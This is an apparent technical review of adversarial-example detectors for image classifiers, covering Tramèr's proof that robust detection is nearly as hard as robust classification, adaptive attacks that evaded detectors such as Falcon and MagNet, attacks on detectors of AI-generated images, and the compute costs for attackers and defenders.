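| Honeypot | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | CIFAR-10 | At most 13% | 83% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | CIFAR-10 | At most 9% | 93% |
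| Steganalysis | ImageNet | 3% | 98.8% |

With a budget of 8 steps, all four success rates were 100%.

The steganalysis detector is the most relevant to large images. It counts how often particular differences between neighbouring pixels follow one another, because an attack can change these counts. Its developers argued that MNIST and CIFAR-10 images contain too few pixels for reliable statistics, so they tested it on ImageNet. Bryniarski and colleagues found that an attacker who knows the detector can still evade it on these larger images, but they tested only the simpler of its two sets of measurements and replaced its final classifier with a small neural network.

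### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

There is a theoretical reason to expect these failures even from well-designed detectors. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that anyone with a robust detector could use it to build a robust classifier. Since robust classifiers are hard to build, robust detectors should be too.

In the proof, a detector either gives an image a label or rejects it. It is robust at distance ε for a clean image x if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. Tramèr turns this detector into a classifier that is robust at ε/2. Suppose an attacker has moved x to x̂, no more than ε/2 away. The classifier works as follows:

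1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and call this image x′.
3. Return the detector's label for x′.

The search must have something to find, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image, but that image can't be far from x:

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

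The detector never accepts an image this close to x with a wrong label, so the label of x′ is correct. The same argument applies to step 1. If the detector can handle changes of up to 8 steps per pixel value, for example, the attacker can use 4 steps and the search another 4.

Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many by choosing the nearest valid message.

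### Why nobody can run the search

The classifier exists in theory, but step 2 is impractical. If each colour value can change by up to 4 levels in either direction, it has nine possible settings. A 32 by 32 colour image then has 9^3,072 candidates, a number with about 2,900 digits. For a 1024 by 1024 image, the number has about three million digits.

A program could search for an accepted image by following gradients instead of checking every candidate. If it found one, the guarantee would hold. But the accepted images might occupy a tiny region, and the search can get stuck before reaching it. Tramèr therefore uses the reduction to check claims about detectors, not to build classifiers.

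The check works because the new classifier needs no training data beyond what the detector used. According to Tramèr, a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computation. An implausibly good classifier therefore remains implausible even if it is slow.

To apply the check, Tramèr adds up the ways in which a protected system can fail:

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + share of attacks missed + error on clean images).

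One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed robust accuracy of at least 75% against L2 perturbations of size 2.9. If that claim were true, a classifier could reach 75% accuracy at size 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Tramèr checked 14 detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. One of the 12 was feature squeezing, whose ImageNet results implied at least 67% accuracy at a perturbation size where the best classifier reached 54%.

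The reduction also works in reverse, turning a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. This again requires an impractical search, and the detector may reject more clean images. Results with mathematical guarantees fit this relationship closely. On CIFAR-10, one detector had a guaranteed accuracy of 37% at a budget of 8, and one classifier had 39% at a budget of 4.

### What the reduction implies for large images

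The proof does not depend on image size, so a robust detector for 1024 by 1024 portraits would imply a robust classifier for them, just as it would for small images.

This changes how to read the finding that fixed-budget attacks are easier to detect in larger images. Lorenz and colleagues' best detector made no errors against PGD and AutoAttack on 128 by 128 faces, and the classifier it protected was 91% accurate on clean images. If that result held for every attack within the same budget, it would imply a classifier that was still 91% accurate under any attack with half the budget. The same detector did no better than chance against minimum-norm attacks, so its perfect score against PGD and AutoAttack did not guarantee that it would detect other attacks.

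Under the reduction, the difficulty of detection at 1024 by 1024 depends on how hard it is to classify images of that size robustly. The reduction does not prove that detection is impossible at that size, or even harder than at 32 by 32. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that ordinary training leaves networks easier to attack as images grow, but averaging the portrait down to a small image first can avoid this. If a classifier that did this were robust, then by the reverse argument a robust detector for the full portrait would also exist, though it might require too much computation to run.

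A detector can also be useful without being robust in Tramèr's sense, because it may stop attackers who don't know about it or who lack the skill or computing power to evade it. The proof doesn't cover stickers or patterned glasses if the attack is limited by the size of the altered patch. The area of a patch does not behave like a distance, so the step that adds two distances of ε/2 fails.

The proof also applies to face recognisers, because for a particular claimed identity a recogniser gives one of two answers, match or no match.

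### Falcon under adaptive attack

Shen and colleagues tested Falcon and several other detectors against attackers who had full knowledge of the detectors. They don't name the dataset for their main comparison. One of Falcon's scores in that comparison is identical to its score on ImageNet with 1,000 classes, so the table uses that dataset for ordinary PGD.

| Detector | Ordinary PGD caught | Orthogonal-PGD caught | False positives |
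|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 60% | 0.1% | 5% |
| MagNet | 66% | 1.3% | 5% |
| CNet | 84% | 48% | 5% |
| RS | 58% | 58% | 10% |
| Falcon | 93% | 64% | 5% |

Feature squeezing and MagNet flagged a smaller share of attacked images than of clean ones. CNet did much better, but it requires the full list of labels the classifier can give.

RS caught as many adaptive attacks as ordinary ones, but its false positive rate was twice that of the other detectors. It adds random noise, while dropout randomisation makes random changes to the network. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on dropout randomisation also did badly. An attack designed to account for the randomness might do better against RS.

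Shen and colleagues also tested two strong adaptive versions of PGD on each of Falcon's datasets, all at a 5% false positive rate.

| Dataset | Image size | Classes | Ordinary PGD caught | Adaptive PGD caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 10 | 92.9% | 66.5% and 68.8% |
| ImageNet-10 | 256 × 256 | 10 | 99.0% | 68.8% and 69.9% |
| ImageNet | 256 × 256 | 1,000 | 93.1% | 60.5% and 64.0% |
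| CelebA | Not given | 100 | 92.5% | 61.2% and 62.5% |

With ten classes, Falcon's results against adaptive attacks were almost the same at 256 by 256 as at 32 by 32. Its results fell when the number of classes rose to 1,000, and fell further, to about 52%, when Shen and colleagues trained it on images from only ten of those classes.

A 62% detection rate gives less protection against an informed attacker than it seems to. Falcon always gives the same image the same score, so an attacker with a copy of Falcon can test images before submitting them and discard any that it would flag. If 38% of attempts pass and the attempts are independent, the attacker needs fewer than three attempts on average to find an image that passes.

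Even 62% may be too high. When Shen and colleagues raised the budget from 8 steps to 75, one attack lowered Falcon's AUROC only from 0.914 to 0.875. A budget of 75 allows very visible changes, as well as every image allowed at a budget of 8, so the AUROC should have fallen much further.

Tramèr's check makes the same problem visible in numbers. Suppose the test used ImageNet with 1,000 classes and that clean and attacked scores follow normal distributions of equal width. An AUROC of 0.875 then corresponds to catching about 49% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate. The classifier was wrong on 21.2% of clean images, so the implied robust accuracy is

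1 − (0.05 + 0.51 + 0.212) ≈ 23%

for a classifier facing a budget of 37.5 steps. The best ImageNet classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached only 5% at a budget of 13. It is more likely that the attack was too weak than that Falcon is this robust. At a budget of 8, the same calculation implies about 34% accuracy at a budget of 4, which is plausible.

### How easily an attacker can change reconstruction error

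Two studies from 2026 tested whether an attacker can directly control the reconstruction error that detectors use to identify AI-generated images. The detectors use this error because a generative model usually rebuilds generated images more accurately than real photographs.

Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Fragile Reconstruction*, attacked three such methods, each trained separately on images from four generators. Every test set contained 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images. With full knowledge of the detector and a budget of 8 steps, the attacks reduced accuracy to nearly 0%. Since half the images were real, the attacks must have made real images look generated as well as generated images look real.

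When the attacker knew neither the detection method nor the generator that produced its training data, detection accuracy was about 50%. For the AEROBLADE method it was exactly 50.00%, which a detector would get by giving every image the same answer. Such an attack may increase only one type of error, which would make the detector less useful to someone who needs to keep that type low. Adversarial training and diffusion-based purification helped only a little. Jiang and colleagues attribute the fragility to the small difference in reconstruction error between real and generated images, which a perturbation can easily overwhelm.

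In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) attacked three detectors that compare an image with an autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The images were 512 by 512, a quarter of the pixels of a 1024 by 1024 portrait. An attack budget of 3 or 4 steps generally lowered the AUROC to 0.5 or below. The attacks also worked when the detector used a different autoencoder from the attacker's, and after JPEG compression or blurring. The sample was small, with 300 generated and 100 real images.

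This evidence applies only partly to adversarial examples. Demchenko and colleagues' attacker had to raise the reconstruction error to make a generated image look real. An attacker facing MagNet has to both keep the error low and fool a classifier, which is harder. Carlini and Wagner showed this is possible on small images, and Jiang and colleagues' results suggest the error can rise or fall on larger ones.

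Demchenko and colleagues also found a possible defence in one detector's optional second score, which is based on how well a diffusion model removes noise from the image's latent code. This score became better at detecting attacked images as the perturbation grew. Combining the two scores weakened one type of attack considerably but helped much less against the other. But the attacker had not targeted the second score.

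### Who pays for a slow detector

Checking a large image takes a lot of computation, and an adaptive attacker has to run the detector many times to evade it. In principle, attacks on 1024 by 1024 images could therefore require more computation than the attacker has.

As a rough estimate, suppose an attack takes 100 steps and each step uses as much compute as three checks, because it needs an ordinary pass plus a gradient computation that takes about twice as long. The attacker then uses the compute of 300 checks per image, while the defender runs one check on every image that anyone submits.

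| Detector | One check at 1024 × 1024 (estimate) | One attack | Checking 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation Forgery | 0.8 s | 4 minutes | 22 hours |
| Falcon | 3.2 s | 16 minutes | 3.7 days |
| EPS-AD | 63 s | 5.3 hours | 73 days |
| Inversion and classification | 22 minutes | 4.6 days | 4.2 years |

These times are for one machine and exclude the protected classifier. If 1 image in 1,000 is adversarial, the defender runs 1,000 checks for every attack, while the attacker runs the equivalent of 300. Slowing the detector down therefore adds more than three times as much computing time for the defender as for the attacker.

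The balance depends on the number of steps in the attack. In the studies that report it, this number ranges from 20, in Demchenko and colleagues' attacks, to 10,000, in Carlini and Wagner's attack on MagNet. With 10,000 steps, one attack on EPS-AD would take about 22 days, which would deter many attackers. But larger images don't necessarily require more steps, because each gradient shows how to change every pixel value at once.

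Defenders also can't rely on memory limits to stop an attacker. An ordinary gradient calculation stores the results of every diffusion step, which would fill the memory of most graphics processors at high resolution. Jiang and colleagues' method uses the same amount of memory however many steps the detector takes, although that amount still grows with image size.

Bryniarski and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single graphics processor. Their attacks took a few minutes for CIFAR-10 and a few hours for ImageNet. They evaded even the steganalysis detector, which could process only about one image a second.

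Slowness would help the defender more when the attacker has little time. If a bank asks for a live photograph and allows one minute, an attack that takes five hours is useless unless the attacker can prepare the image in advance and feed it into the camera software. Keeping the detector secret also helps, because an attacker without a copy may have to submit many test images, which the defender can limit, charge for or investigate. But MagNet failed against attackers who did not have its weights, so secrecy can't be the only protection.

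A developer could also use the computation for training. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) describes a way to train a detector on adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts each image to evade the detector and the developer adjusts the detector in response. With 40 attack steps per image, training would take roughly 40 times as much computation as usual. The developer would need this extra computation only when training or updating the detector, and checking an image would take no longer than before.
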